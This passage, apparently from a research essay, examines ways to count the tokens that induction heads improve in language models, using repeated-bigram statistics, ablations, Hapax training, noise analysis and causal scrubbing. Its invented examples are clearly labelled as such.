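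The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. Each subcomponent is a piece of a single weight matrix, and one skill could easily use many of them, so 205 is not a count of quanta. But the decomposition allows any number of mechanisms to serve the same token, whereas QDG assigns each token to one of 400 clusters. The researcher also does not fix the total number in use beforehand. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a somewhat stricter count.

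The result still only approximates the model. Keeping just the subcomponents marked as needed raised the mean loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, as large an increase as losing a skill that saves 2 nats on one token in nine. The output held up fairly well when short searches looked for damaging removals, but it collapsed under longer searches.

In the model's second layer, a pair of subcomponents works across several attention heads to direct attention to the previous token and other recent ones. The model needs one of them on 96.7% of tokens and the other on 99.8%. Induction depends on attention to the previous token, but evidently so does nearly everything else the model does, so counting the tokens that use this part of the circuit would give almost no information about how many use induction. If other models are similar, this may also have made induction harder for QDG to isolate, since a mechanism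 that nearly all tokens share can't distinguish one group from the rest.

Bushnaq and colleagues cover induction in two papers but do not give it a detailed case study. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applies parameter decomposition to a transformer trained on an artificial task that requires an induction head, and it recovers the circuit. This is a useful check of the method, but a model trained only on induction can't show how the skill fits among others. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines ordinary language and reports at least four components with induction-like activity on a single test sentence about people's names. These could be separate skills or parts of one, so the measured frequency of induction would depend on whether one counts tokens that need any of the four components or only those that need a particular one.

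## Counting the tokens that induction improves

A more direct approach than clustering is to choose a rule for what counts as an induction token and count the tokens in a text that meet it. Researchers have used several rules, and the totals differ widely. Some rules cover tokens on which induction could help, while others cover tokens that a model actually predicts better.

### Five rules applied to one passage

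Here is an invented passage of 22 tokens, in which every word is one token:

> Nora Vance sold the old mill to the town and the town thanked Nora Vance but Nora kept the old mill sign

Two rules for counting these tokens use only the text. The bigram rule counts each token that completes a bigram (a pair of neighbouring tokens) that has already appeared. Four tokens qualify: the second "town", the second "Vance", the second "old" and the second "mill". The trigram rule counts each token that completes an earlier trigram, and only the second "mill" qualifies, by completing "the old mill". *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* used the trigram rule to filter its data before clustering by gradients.

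Another rule is to count the tokens that an induction head would copy correctly. Suppose the head always copies whatever followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. It correctly predicts "town", "Vance" and "mill" but misses the second "old", because the most recent "the" was followed by "town". It also makes five other wrong predictions, such as "Vance" where the passage has "kept".

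The remaining two rules need losses. Suppose the phase change affects only seven tokens, with these invented losses in nats:

| Token | Before the phase change | After it | After it, with induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| town (second) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Nora (second) | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Vance (second) | 6.5 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| Nora (third) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| kept | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
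| old (second) | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| mill (second) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

If we ignore changes smaller than 0.5 nats, five tokens improve across the phase change. Two of them are repeats of "Nora", which don't complete any earlier bigram. In this example the model has also learned that names tend to recur, which doesn't involve induction heads. Removing the induction heads increases the loss only on "Vance" and "mill", since other parts of the model can still predict "town" fairly well.

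| Rule | Tokens counted | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes an earlier bigram | 4 | 18% | Opportunity |
| Completes an earlier trigram | 1 | 5% | Opportunity, more strictly |
| An induction head copies the right token | 3 | 14% | Successful copying |
| Loss falls across the phase change | 5 | 23% | Benefit from any cause |
| Loss rises without induction heads | 2 | 9% | Benefit from those heads |

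Successful copying falls between opportunity and benefit, because a head can copy the right token when the model would have predicted it anyway.

The phase change lowers the total loss on the passage by 12.9 nats, and removing the induction heads raises it by 7.6 nats. Measured by total loss, the heads account for 59% of the improvement, although only 9% of the tokens depend on them.

### Repeated bigrams in real text

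Aoyama and colleagues split the bigram rule into two parts. Frequency is how often a token repeats one that appeared earlier. Reliability is how often the token after a repeat matches one that followed an earlier occurrence. Multiplying them gives the share of tokens that complete a repeated bigram. In the passage above, frequency is 9 in 22 and reliability is 4 in 9, which gives the same 4 in 22 as before.

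Frequency and reliability don't equally affect whether a model learns induction. Aoyama and colleagues trained small two-layer models on artificial text with natural word-pair statistics and controlled both values. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 but not with the values swapped, even though 3% of tokens completed a repeated bigram in both cases. A count of repeated bigrams therefore leaves out something that affects whether a model learns induction.

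*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives figures for ordinary text. It examined 100,000 sequences of 512 tokens from Dolma, the corpus used to train the OLMo-2 models. One group of tokens stood out: their contexts were unlike most others in the data, yet a model with 1 billion parameters predicted them almost exactly as a 13-billion-parameter model did. The paper looked for repetition inside and outside this group:

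| | Inside the group | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token appeared earlier | 74% | 47% |
| Token completes an earlier bigram | 61% | 11.2% |
| Previous two tokens appeared earlier | 36% | 11% |
| Token completes an earlier trigram | 33% | 3.4% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a reliability of about 82% inside the group and 24% outside it. A model that copied an earlier continuation whenever it could would therefore usually be right inside the group, which probably explains how a small model can do so well in unfamiliar contexts. It would usually be wrong on the other tokens, which make up most of Dolma. The paper does not give the size of the group, so we know only that the overall share of repeated bigrams is above 11.2%.

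Many of the examples it lists are word fragments, such as a piece of the biblical name "Abimelech". When a tokenizer splits a rare name into four pieces, repeating the name once creates three repeated bigrams. Aoyama and colleagues note that this inflates the count.

Şahin and colleagues applied the same bigram rule to the Pile and found 31.7%, nearly three times the Dolma figure. They used the training set-up of the Pythia models, whose contexts are 2,048 tokens long, so a typical token had about four times as much earlier text to match. The type of text also matters. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared sources within RedPajama, another large corpus, and found more repeated bigrams in scientific papers, computer code and technical question-and-answer pages than in books, Wikipedia or general web pages. Papers repeat terminology and citations, and code repeats the names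 of variables and functions.

Şahin and colleagues also tried a looser rule that accepts near matches. For instance, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.84. Counting any pair in which both tokens had a similarity above 0.3 to those in an earlier pair raised the share from 31.7% to 52.5%. That threshold is very permissive, and they treat this version as a stress test.

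Arora and colleagues counted a token only if it completed a bigram that had already appeared in the context and that occurred at most 1,250 times in 10 billion tokens of training data. The frequency limit excludes common pairs like "of the". Only 6.4% of tokens in the Pile met both conditions.

| Source | Text and tokenizer | Context length | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Şahin and colleagues | Pile, Pythia | 2,048 | Earlier bigram, near matches allowed | 52.5% |
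| Şahin and colleagues | Pile, Pythia | 2,048 | Earlier bigram | 31.7% |
| *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* | Dolma, OLMo-2 | 512 | Earlier bigram | 11.2%, excluding the unusual group |
| Arora and colleagues | Pile, GPT-2 | 2,048 | Earlier bigram, rare in training | 6.4% |
| *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* | Dolma, OLMo-2 | 512 | Earlier trigram | 3.4%, excluding the unusual group |

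All of these shares measure how often induction could apply. They depend on the text and the tokenizer, so they would be the same even for a model that could not perform induction.

If we compare the two exact-match figures for the Pile and ignore the difference in tokenizers, only about a fifth of repeated bigrams are rare in training, so a model has some chance of predicting the other four-fifths from memory. But the limit of 1,250 occurrences is low enough to exclude many familiar names, and an induction head could still help with those by making one of several memorised continuations more likely.

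*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* does not report what share of tokens matched its trigram filter. The 3.4% figure from Dolma is probably too low for the paper's data, because the paper applied the filter to tokens the model already predicted well, and repeated text is easier to predict.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) extends the rule to repeated sequences of any length. It reports percentages for each attention head. These show how heads specialise but can't be added up to give a share of the text.

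### What attention gains on rare repeated pairs

Arora and colleagues also measured how well models predict the tokens they had counted, to find out why convolution-based models lagged slightly behind transformers. A convolution combines earlier tokens using weights that depend on how far back each token is, not on what it is. Finding a particular earlier word is therefore harder with convolution than with attention when the word could be at any position.

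They trained models of both kinds on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. These are the losses in nats for models of 125 to 169 million parameters. H3, Hyena and RWKV combine convolutions with gating, which multiplies one signal by another, but the long-convolution model has no gating.

| Model | All tokens | Rare repeated bigrams | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Hyena | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 |
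| RWKV | 2.45 | 1.74 | 2.51 |
| H3 | 2.49 | 1.91 | 2.53 |
| Long convolution | 2.83 | 3.24 | 2.80 |

Hyena and RWKV match attention on ordinary tokens but do much worse on rare repeated bigrams. To express this as a share, Arora and colleagues calculated

share of gap = (difference in loss on rare repeated bigrams × their share of tokens) / difference in mean loss

and capped the result at 100%. For the gated models, the average was 82%.

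That 82% is a share of the loss gap between two kinds of model, not the share of a transformer's learning that induction accounts for. The gap is small, with Hyena's mean loss only 0.05 nats above attention's. The 82% is also an average of nine comparisons that range from 58% to 100%, and it leaves out the largest pair, two models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. For that pair the share was 40%. The reported losses imply that about 11% of tokens were in the rare group for that pair, so the same nominal rule may have selected a different set of tokens.

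Hyena's larger size did not make up for its lack of attention. On rare repeated bigrams, a transformer with 73 million parameters had a loss of 0.88 nats, while the Hyena model with 1.4 billion had a loss of 1.23. The difference was greatest for the rarest bigrams. Among models of about 350 million parameters, Hyena's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 1.85 points higher than the attention model's across all rare repeated bigrams, but 12 points higher on those that had appeared only once in training.

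Comparing the long-convolution model with attention gives a rough estimate of how much a model can gain from looking back at earlier tokens. The long-convolution model's loss is 2.5 nats higher on rare repeated bigrams, which make up 6.4% of tokens, so this gap adds about 0.16 nats to its mean loss. Some of the gap may reflect general weakness, since the model is worse on other tokens too. But the model may also do some copying, in which case the comparison understates the benefit.

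Arora and colleagues then tested the explanation more directly by building hybrids. They replaced fewer than 10% of the layers in a convolutional model with ones that could respond to the content of the text, in some versions applying attention only where a bigram repeated. The hybrids closed more than 80% of the gap, and the best sparse-attention ones closed 97.4%. Attention therefore keeps most of its advantage over these convolutional models when it is applied only to a small, well-chosen set of tokens.

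One hybrid also shows why mean loss is a poor guide to copying. Adding attention over the last 256 tokens to Hyena brought its mean loss down to 2.37 nats, below the pure attention model's 2.40, because its loss on other tokens was lower. On rare repeated bigrams, its loss was still 1.23, compared with 0.77 for the attention model. Most repeats in the Pile come within 100 tokens of the earlier occurrence, but some come much later, including names that return after more than 700 tokens, and a 256-token window misses these.

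These experiments compare architectures, so they measure the whole effect of attention on repeated bigrams. Induction heads probably cause much of that effect, but Arora and colleagues did not remove them to check.

### Training without the loss on repeated bigrams

Şahin and colleagues changed the training instead. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile but ignored its loss on the 13.2 billion that completed a repeat of an earlier bigram. Those tokens still served as context. The researchers call the method Hapax, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

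At the end of training, the model's accuracy at copying, measured by continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model, and 89% lower with the near-match rule. Only one attention head ever scored above 80% on attending to the right earlier token, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model.

Ignoring almost a third of the training signal might damage any skill, so Şahin and colleagues ran a control that ignored the same number of tokens in each context, chosen at random:

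| After 5,000 steps | Accuracy on random repeats | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 93.7% | 2.67 nats |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 nats |
| Repeated bigrams ignored | 13.3% | 3.76 nats |

The control shows that the choice of tokens caused the damage. Nearly all the pressure to learn copying comes from tokens that complete a repeated bigram, but most of those tokens may not need induction to be predicted. A few rare names and phrases among the 31.7% could supply most of the pressure, and pairs like "of the" very little.

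The extra 1.09 nats of loss almost certainly overstates the value of induction. If repeated bigrams are as common in the validation text, it would amount to about 3.4 nats for each one. During training, only tokens that did not complete a repeated bigram counted towards the loss, so the model could lower its loss by learning to avoid repetition, and it seems to have done so. Its accuracy on repeated passages of natural text fell as training went on, and 6 of the 10 heads that best matched repeated sequences made the correct token less likely, compared with 2 of 10 in the normal model. The 1.09 nats therefore combines the loss of induction with a learned bias against repeating anything, including common pairs that the model could otherwise have memorised.

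Other abilities suffered surprisingly little. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks in which the model sees five examples and must produce a new answer, such as the capital of another country. Average accuracy was 19.5% for the Hapax model and 20.6% for the normal one. In some tasks the right answer often appeared among the examples, so a model could score by copying it. When the examples never contained the right answer, the Hapax model did better, scoring 22.1% against the normal model's 15.1%.

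The averages hide large differences between tasks. The Hapax model was much better at putting verbs into the past tense (78% against 55%) but much worse at naming the first of three listed items (19% against 95%), which requires copying. Both models had low accuracy on many tasks, as expected at this size. The main comparison uses one random seed, but two further seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends. The results make it unlikely that this kind of few-shot learning depends on strong copying.

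### Removing heads and the missing count

Removing induction heads from a trained model avoids training it against repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a well-controlled experiment of this kind on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted tokens no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. The sequences were designed so that models had to learn their structure from the context, so the experiment doesn't measure what share of tokens induction improves in ordinary text.

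Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small models and measured the effect on ordinary text. In the models without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads raised the score, probably because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from copying. The change in score therefore can't replace a count of the tokens that a removal hurts.

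The count also depends on which heads a researcher removes. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. Removing the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The loss on the exact token would then rise even though the model could still predict roughly what came next. Removing both kinds of head would give a larger count, and some of the extra tokens would not complete any repeated bigram, because concept-copying heads also help with translation.

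No published study appears to have counted the tokens that improve across the induction phase change. Olsson and colleagues had suitable data, since for every snapshot they saved the losses on all 512 tokens of 10,000 examples, or 5.12 million token instances. But their analyses of these losses used either one token per example or the average loss at each position.

With those losses, one could compare a snapshot from before the phase change with one from after it, and count the tokens whose loss fell and those whose loss rose by at least a chosen number of nats. Grouping the tokens by whether they complete a bigram that appeared earlier in the text would show whether the improvements occur where induction could help. A one-layer model trained on the same text would show how many tokens improve over the same period without induction heads.

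### A consistency check

Without a direct count, we can at least ask what size of benefit different shares would require. The following is an original calculation, not a published result. During the phase change the in-context learning score rises by about 0.25 nats. If induction supplies the whole rise, and helps a share s of tokens at position 500 but none at position 50, the average gain per token is

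gain = 0.25 / s

If induction improves 7.9% of tokens, the share that the quantization model predicts from the Pythia exponent, the gain on each is about 3.2 nats, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 24. If it improves 30%, close to the share of repeated bigrams in the Pile, the gain is about 0.8 nats, which slightly more than doubles that probability.

Both are possible, but 3.2 nats is a large average improvement. A token's loss would have to fall from 4 nats to 0.8, which is about the loss the small attention models reached on rare repeated bigrams. As a rough comparison, the long-convolution models of Arora and colleagues had losses on those tokens 1.9 to 2.8 nats higher than attention models did, across three model sizes. If induction produced gains of that size, it would have to help 9% to 13% of tokens at position 500. The share would be higher if it also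 helped many common pairs by smaller amounts.

This is only a rough bound. Induction must already help some tokens at position 50, and the score subtracts that gain. If it helped 3% of tokens there and 7.9% at position 500, the required gain would rise from 3.2 to 5.1 nats, which is hard to believe as an average. Some tokens also get worse, like "kept" in the invented passage, so the others must improve more to produce the same net change. But if induction supplies only part of the rise in the score, the required gain is smaller.

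The share in the calculation also applies only to position 500, whereas the quantization model predicts an average over all positions. In a 512-token sample, the average will be lower than the share at position 500 because early tokens have little to copy from, but in a longer context it could be higher. A predicted average of 7.9% could therefore be compatible with 10% or more at position 500, which would reduce the required gain to 2.5 nats or less.

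## Checking whether a count can be trusted

Counting the tokens that improved during the induction phase change takes only a few lines of code if losses were saved before and after it, but it is harder to tell how many improved because of induction. Losses on single tokens fluctuate, the model learns other skills in the same window, and the obvious check, removing the induction heads, has side effects.

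### Improvements that are only noise

A given snapshot gives the same loss every time on the same token instance, so the noise comes from training. Each update shifts the weights a little, and a token's loss wanders from snapshot to snapshot even if the model has learned nothing new about it. Suppose these fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. By an original calculation, the change between two snapshots then has a standard deviation of

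√(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 nats

A threshold of 0.5 nats lies 1.18 standard deviations from zero. A normal variable exceeds that 12% of the time, so about 12% of unchanged tokens would appear to have improved. If induction really improved 8% of tokens by 2 nats each, the count would be 19%.

Raising the threshold to 1 nat cuts the false improvements to 0.9% but misses every token with a smaller real gain. Averaging the losses over four snapshots at each end also gives 0.9% and keeps the threshold at 0.5 nats. Neighbouring snapshots probably share some of their fluctuations, which would make averaging less effective.

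Another correction is to subtract the number of tokens that got worse, but this undercounts the improvements if induction also makes some tokens worse, as it does the first "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter passage. Noise makes as many unchanged tokens seem worse as better, so the false improvements should cancel, but the tokens that induction truly made worse are subtracted too. Suppose induction improves 8,000 of 100,000 tokens by 2 nats and worsens 3,000 by 1 nat. With the same noise, about 18,600 tokens seem to improve and 13,300 seem to get worse. The difference is about 5,300, a third below the true 8,000.

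There is some evidence that induction makes some predictions worse. Şahin and colleagues found that their Hapax model, trained without the loss on repeated bigrams, had lower losses than the normal model at positions where copying could not give the right answer. Part of that advantage may come from the Hapax model's learned bias against repetition, which happens to be right at these positions.

Measuring the false improvements directly is safer. Two snapshots taken close together just before the phase change differ mostly by noise, so the share of tokens that "improve" between them estimates the false positive rate. The measurement should be repeated just after the phase change, in case the noise has grown.

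Selecting tokens by their improvement also exaggerates how much they improved. In the example, unchanged tokens that pass the 0.5-nat threshold by chance seem to improve by 0.7 nats on average, which would add about 0.08 nats of false improvement to the mean loss. Choosing the tokens with one pair of snapshots and measuring their improvement with another pair avoids this.

The mean loss can be stable across runs even when the losses on individual tokens are noisy. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model, with different initial weights and data order, the mean loss had a standard deviation of only about 0.008. If each token's loss varied independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the mean over 10,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of just 0.003 nats.

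#### Which tokens are noisiest

The noise is worst on the kinds of tokens that induction is supposed to help predict. Chang and colleagues found larger fluctuations late in training on rare tokens and on tokens that are hard to predict from the four before them. Longer contexts also made predictions slightly less stable. The later pieces of a split word reached low losses but varied more between training runs.

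This weakens the case for simply raising the threshold. Suppose a tenth of tokens fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.7 nats and the rest with 0.2, which gives about the same overall spread as before. At a threshold of 1 nat, 1.6% of unchanged tokens pass instead of 0.9%, and nearly all of them come from the noisy tenth. Text features can't reliably identify that tenth, so the noise has to be measured for each token. The six features that Chang and colleagues tried explained only 31.5% of the variation in fluctuations within a run.

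It also changes during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of five training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs' predictions grew more alike until step 256, then rapidly less alike until about step 2,000, even though the mean loss fell throughout. They then slowly converged again in the larger models, but hardly at all in the smallest. Pythia's induction heads should begin to form at about step 390, during the period of divergence, and in-context learning rose towards the end of that period. Predictions diverged most for rare tokens and content words, such as nouns and verbs.

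A noise estimate from the end of training could therefore be too low for the phase change. But differences between runs aren't all noise, because one run may have learned to use the context earlier than another, so nearby snapshots of one run are better for estimating noise. Separate runs are more useful for testing whether the final share is reproducible. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 extra Pythia runs, nine for each of the five sizes, with about 7,000 snapshots. They found that training dynamics were highly consistent overall but that a few runs were outliers, which is a good reason not to rely on a single run.

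### Other reasons a repeated token gets easier

A model's predictions of tokens that complete repeated bigrams can improve during the phase change even if induction plays no part. The model may have learned the phrase from its training data or become better at grammar. Şahin and colleagues saw this when they tested models on passages from Wikipedia articles repeated twice. Early in training, the Hapax model's accuracy on the second copy rose, but its accuracy on the same passages without repetition reached the same level, so ordinary language modelling, not copying, explained the rise.

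General improvement also breaks the symmetry that subtraction relies on. If everything else the model learns in the window lowers every loss by 0.1 nats, 17% of the tokens that induction doesn't affect will pass the 0.5-nat threshold, and only 8% will seem to get worse by as much. Subtracting the second figure from the first still leaves 9% of those tokens wrongly counted as improvements.

Matched controls deal with both problems. The control for each token that completes a repeated bigram is a token elsewhere in the same kind of text that doesn't complete one but is otherwise as similar as possible. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest matching on a token's frequency and its probability given the four preceding tokens. Together these explained 59% of the variation in final loss, and four more features added only 2 percentage points. Frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in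 when a token was learned. Position in the document and position within a split word are worth matching too, because they affect the noise.

Suppose repeated bigrams make up 30% of a text, and 45% of these tokens improve by more than 0.5 nats, compared with 20% of their controls. With this difference of 25 percentage points, induction would account for improvements on about 7.5% of all tokens. Chance improvements are as common among the controls as among the repeated bigrams, so the comparison removes them from the count without using the tokens that got worse.

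Controls should also follow a token that is new to the context. In the invented passage from the previous section, "kept" doesn't complete a repeated bigram, but it follows "Nora", which came before "Vance" earlier in the text. Induction favors "Vance" here and so raises the loss on "kept". Using such tokens as controls would inflate the apparent benefit of induction, so they should be counted separately.

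#### What a one-layer model adds

Matching can't remove skills that help specifically with repeated text but don't involve induction. Olsson and colleagues point out that one-layer models have basic copying heads, which can raise the probability of words that have already appeared whatever came before them. Such heads would help with a repeated "Vance" even after a word other than "Nora". A one-layer model trained on the same text shows how much of the gain is available without an induction circuit. With invented figures, in nats:

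| Fall in loss over the window | Repeated bigrams | Matched controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| One-layer model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Repetition is worth 0.9 nats to the two-layer model, but 0.2 of that is available without induction, which leaves 0.7.

The remaining 0.7 nats could still include other skills that need two layers. Olsson and colleagues consider this possibility the most compelling alternative to their own account. Their altered architecture lets even a one-layer model match on the preceding token, so comparing it with an ordinary one-layer model would hold depth fixed and change little except the ability to perform induction. Access to the preceding token could also help with other things, though.

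The choice of the later snapshot also matters. Olsson and colleagues are more confident that induction heads explain most in-context learning at the phase change than at the end of training. The in-context learning score stays near 0.4 nats, but the loss at token 50 keeps falling, and the model may need additional mechanisms to gain the same 0.4 nats from a better starting point. A count over a longer gap between snapshots would include more of these mechanisms' effects.

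### Removing the heads

Removing attention heads directly tests their effect, and Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times, though only in their small models. In models without MLP layers, they found that induction heads supply almost all of the in-context learning score. The evidence is weaker for small models with MLP layers, where part of the score could come from interactions between MLP and attention layers.

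Another reason the small models without MLP layers are the easiest case is that their induction heads are in the last layer, so no later layer could react to their removal. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most induction heads are in the first half of the network, with many layers after them.

The score can mislead even in the easy case, since removing most of the *other* heads raised it. Suppose induction can predict 5% of tokens at position 50 and 20% at position 500, and removing some unrelated head adds 0.5 nats to the loss on every token except the ones induction can predict. The loss rises by 0.475 nats at position 50 and by 0.4 at position 500, so the score goes up by 0.075 nats even though the model has only got worse. Counting tokens avoids this particular error because the per-token losses show the damage.

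A count based on removing heads includes tokens for which induction is necessary, but misses those the model could predict equally well another way. If a model could predict "York" after "New" either from memory or by copying, removing one route alone would barely change the loss. For the same reason, the effects of removing heads one at a time needn't add up to the effect of removing them all, so the count should be based on removing the whole group together. It should also include a control that removes the same number of random heads, as *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* does.

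#### Choosing which heads to remove

Researchers usually identify induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, which misses some heads that match more loosely. A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that used the attention viewer HeadVis found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match on something more abstract than the exact token, a behaviour the usual score doesn't track.

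A head can also get a higher score without having learned to copy. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer in a trained model, which carried information about previous tokens, and inserted it into a version of the model with random weights. The highest matching score among the random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is far below the score of a strong induction head, about 0.8, but a lenient cut-off could count such heads as induction heads.

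Some heads that pass the test also have other functions. One head in Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for attending to the right token in random sequences. It also attended to the matching words in translated sentences, so removing it could affect translation too.

An alternative is to leave the heads in place and block the attention that induction relies on. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes an "attention knockout" that stops a token from attending to whatever followed similar tokens earlier in the text. It tests both this knockout and the removal of the top 1% and 3% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Those experiments concern pattern matching and language tasks, so they don't supply the missing count. Applying the same knockout to ordinary text and recording the loss on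 every token would come close to supplying it.

### When the rest of the model compensates

Later parts of a network can partly make up for a missing earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one layer of attention heads was removed, a later layer seemed to take over its function. If later layers make up for removed induction heads in the same way, the loss on a token may hardly rise even though those heads normally predict it, and the count will be too low.

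Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads in several model families. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of the Pile. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

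Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and extremely noisy from token to token. Sometimes the model repaired almost nothing, and sometimes it overcorrected and predicted the token better without the head. This noise is a much bigger problem for counting tokens than for finding circuits, where a researcher only needs to know whether a head matters at all.

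One cause is almost trivial. Just before producing the logits, a transformer rescales its final vector by dividing it by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the vector counts for more. For a head that nothing later depends on, the change in the correct token's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

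With an original logit of 10, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a head that contributed 0.5, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

Another cause is that some neurons partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

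Olsson and colleagues removed heads by setting their output to zero, the method that Rushing and Nanda found disturbs the rescaling most. On the tokens that one Pythia-160M head helped most, zeroing its output shortened the final vector every time, while replacing it with output from unrelated text did so 91% of the time. Rushing and Nanda recommend either not zeroing the output or holding the rescaling fixed.

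Self-repair may affect induction less. Rushing and Nanda say that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, and suggest that these heads may do something too basic for other heads to duplicate. But they call this observation anecdotal, so it should be tested before anyone relies on it. A simple test would compare each induction head's direct effect with the change in logits after its removal, on repeated bigrams only.

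### Do the heads follow the rule used for counting?

Replacement tests instead check whether a simple description of the heads can stand in for the real ones. In the test by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, idealised attention kept about two-thirds to three-quarters of the induction head's effect. This test was fairly lenient because it idealised only the attention and let the rest of the circuit run as usual.

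Redwood's follow-up, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, is stricter. In causal scrubbing, a researcher states which inputs to a part of the model matter and replaces all its other inputs with ones from a random text. If the statement is right, the loss should stay the same. The model had no MLP layers and two layers of eight heads, with two induction heads among them. The test used contexts ending in a token after which induction tends to beat word-pair statistics. Giving the induction heads a random text instead of the real one raised the mean loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Redwood reported each result as the percentage of that 0.053 difference recovered.

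The textbook three-step account limits what an induction head uses in three ways, which Redwood tested separately and then together.

| What the test allowed the heads to use | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Only the attended token itself, for what to copy | 90% |
| Only the previous-token head's records, for what to search through | 79% |
| Only the current token, for what to search for | 51% |
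| All three restrictions together | 35% |

The description of copying is nearly right, but the description of searching leaves out a lot. Accounting for where the first-layer heads attend on average brought the combined figure to 62%, and letting the search use the last three tokens brought it to 76%. The best version reached 91% by also leaving several first-layer heads untouched, but it is a much less specific claim than another version that recovered 86%.

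These percentages can be negative or exceed 100%, so they aren't true fractions or shares of tokens. They also fall when the test covers all tokens instead of only the selected contexts. *Some common confusion about induction heads* leaves open whether the textbook account is mostly right but missing some details, or describes only a small part of what the heads do.

A repeated bigram only roughly approximates what the heads respond to. In this model they used the tokens before the current one, so the benefit probably depends on the length of the match. Reporting results separately for matches of one, two, and three or more tokens would show whether it does. Tokens that improve without completing an exact repeat should stay in the count as a separate group, because some of them may reflect fuzzy matching.

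### Carrying a share over to other models and text

A count that is right for one experiment may not hold for another. For example, it can change with context length even if the model and the text stay the same. Suppose induction improves 2% of tokens in the first 50 positions, 8% from there to position 500, and 14% beyond that. The average is 7.6% in a 512-token context and 12.4% in a 2,048-token one. Two studies reporting these averages could seem to disagree even though their results match at every position they share.

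The context length used in training also affects how strong the induction heads become. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on 1 billion tokens with contexts from 4 to 2,048 tokens. Longer contexts gave a steeper rise in the heads' matching scores, and no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. They then held context length fixed and varied how many training chunks contained repeated bigrams. More repetition gave stronger heads without detectably changing when they emerged, and none formed at the 30% setting.

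So repetitive text raises the share in two ways, by offering more opportunities for induction and by training heads that use them better. Models don't need a fixed minimum context length to learn induction, though. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned it on artificial data with a context of four tokens. Whether they learn it presumably depends on how often copying within the context improves prediction.

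A small amount of duplicated text can distort a count disproportionately. If 2% of contexts contain the same passage in both halves, nearly every token in the second copy completes a repeat, which adds about 1 percentage point to the share of tokens that do so. If each of those tokens gains 3 nats, they add 0.03 nats to the fall in mean loss, the same amount as if 6% of tokens gained half a nat each. When the duplicates are in separate contexts, the model may instead memorise the passage and have less use for induction. It helps to remove duplicates from the test text, or at least to report the share with and without them.

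Tokenizers create a similar problem on a smaller scale, because each repeat of a word that is split into several tokens adds repeated bigrams. Summing the losses within each word and counting words instead of tokens makes results from different tokenizers easier to compare.

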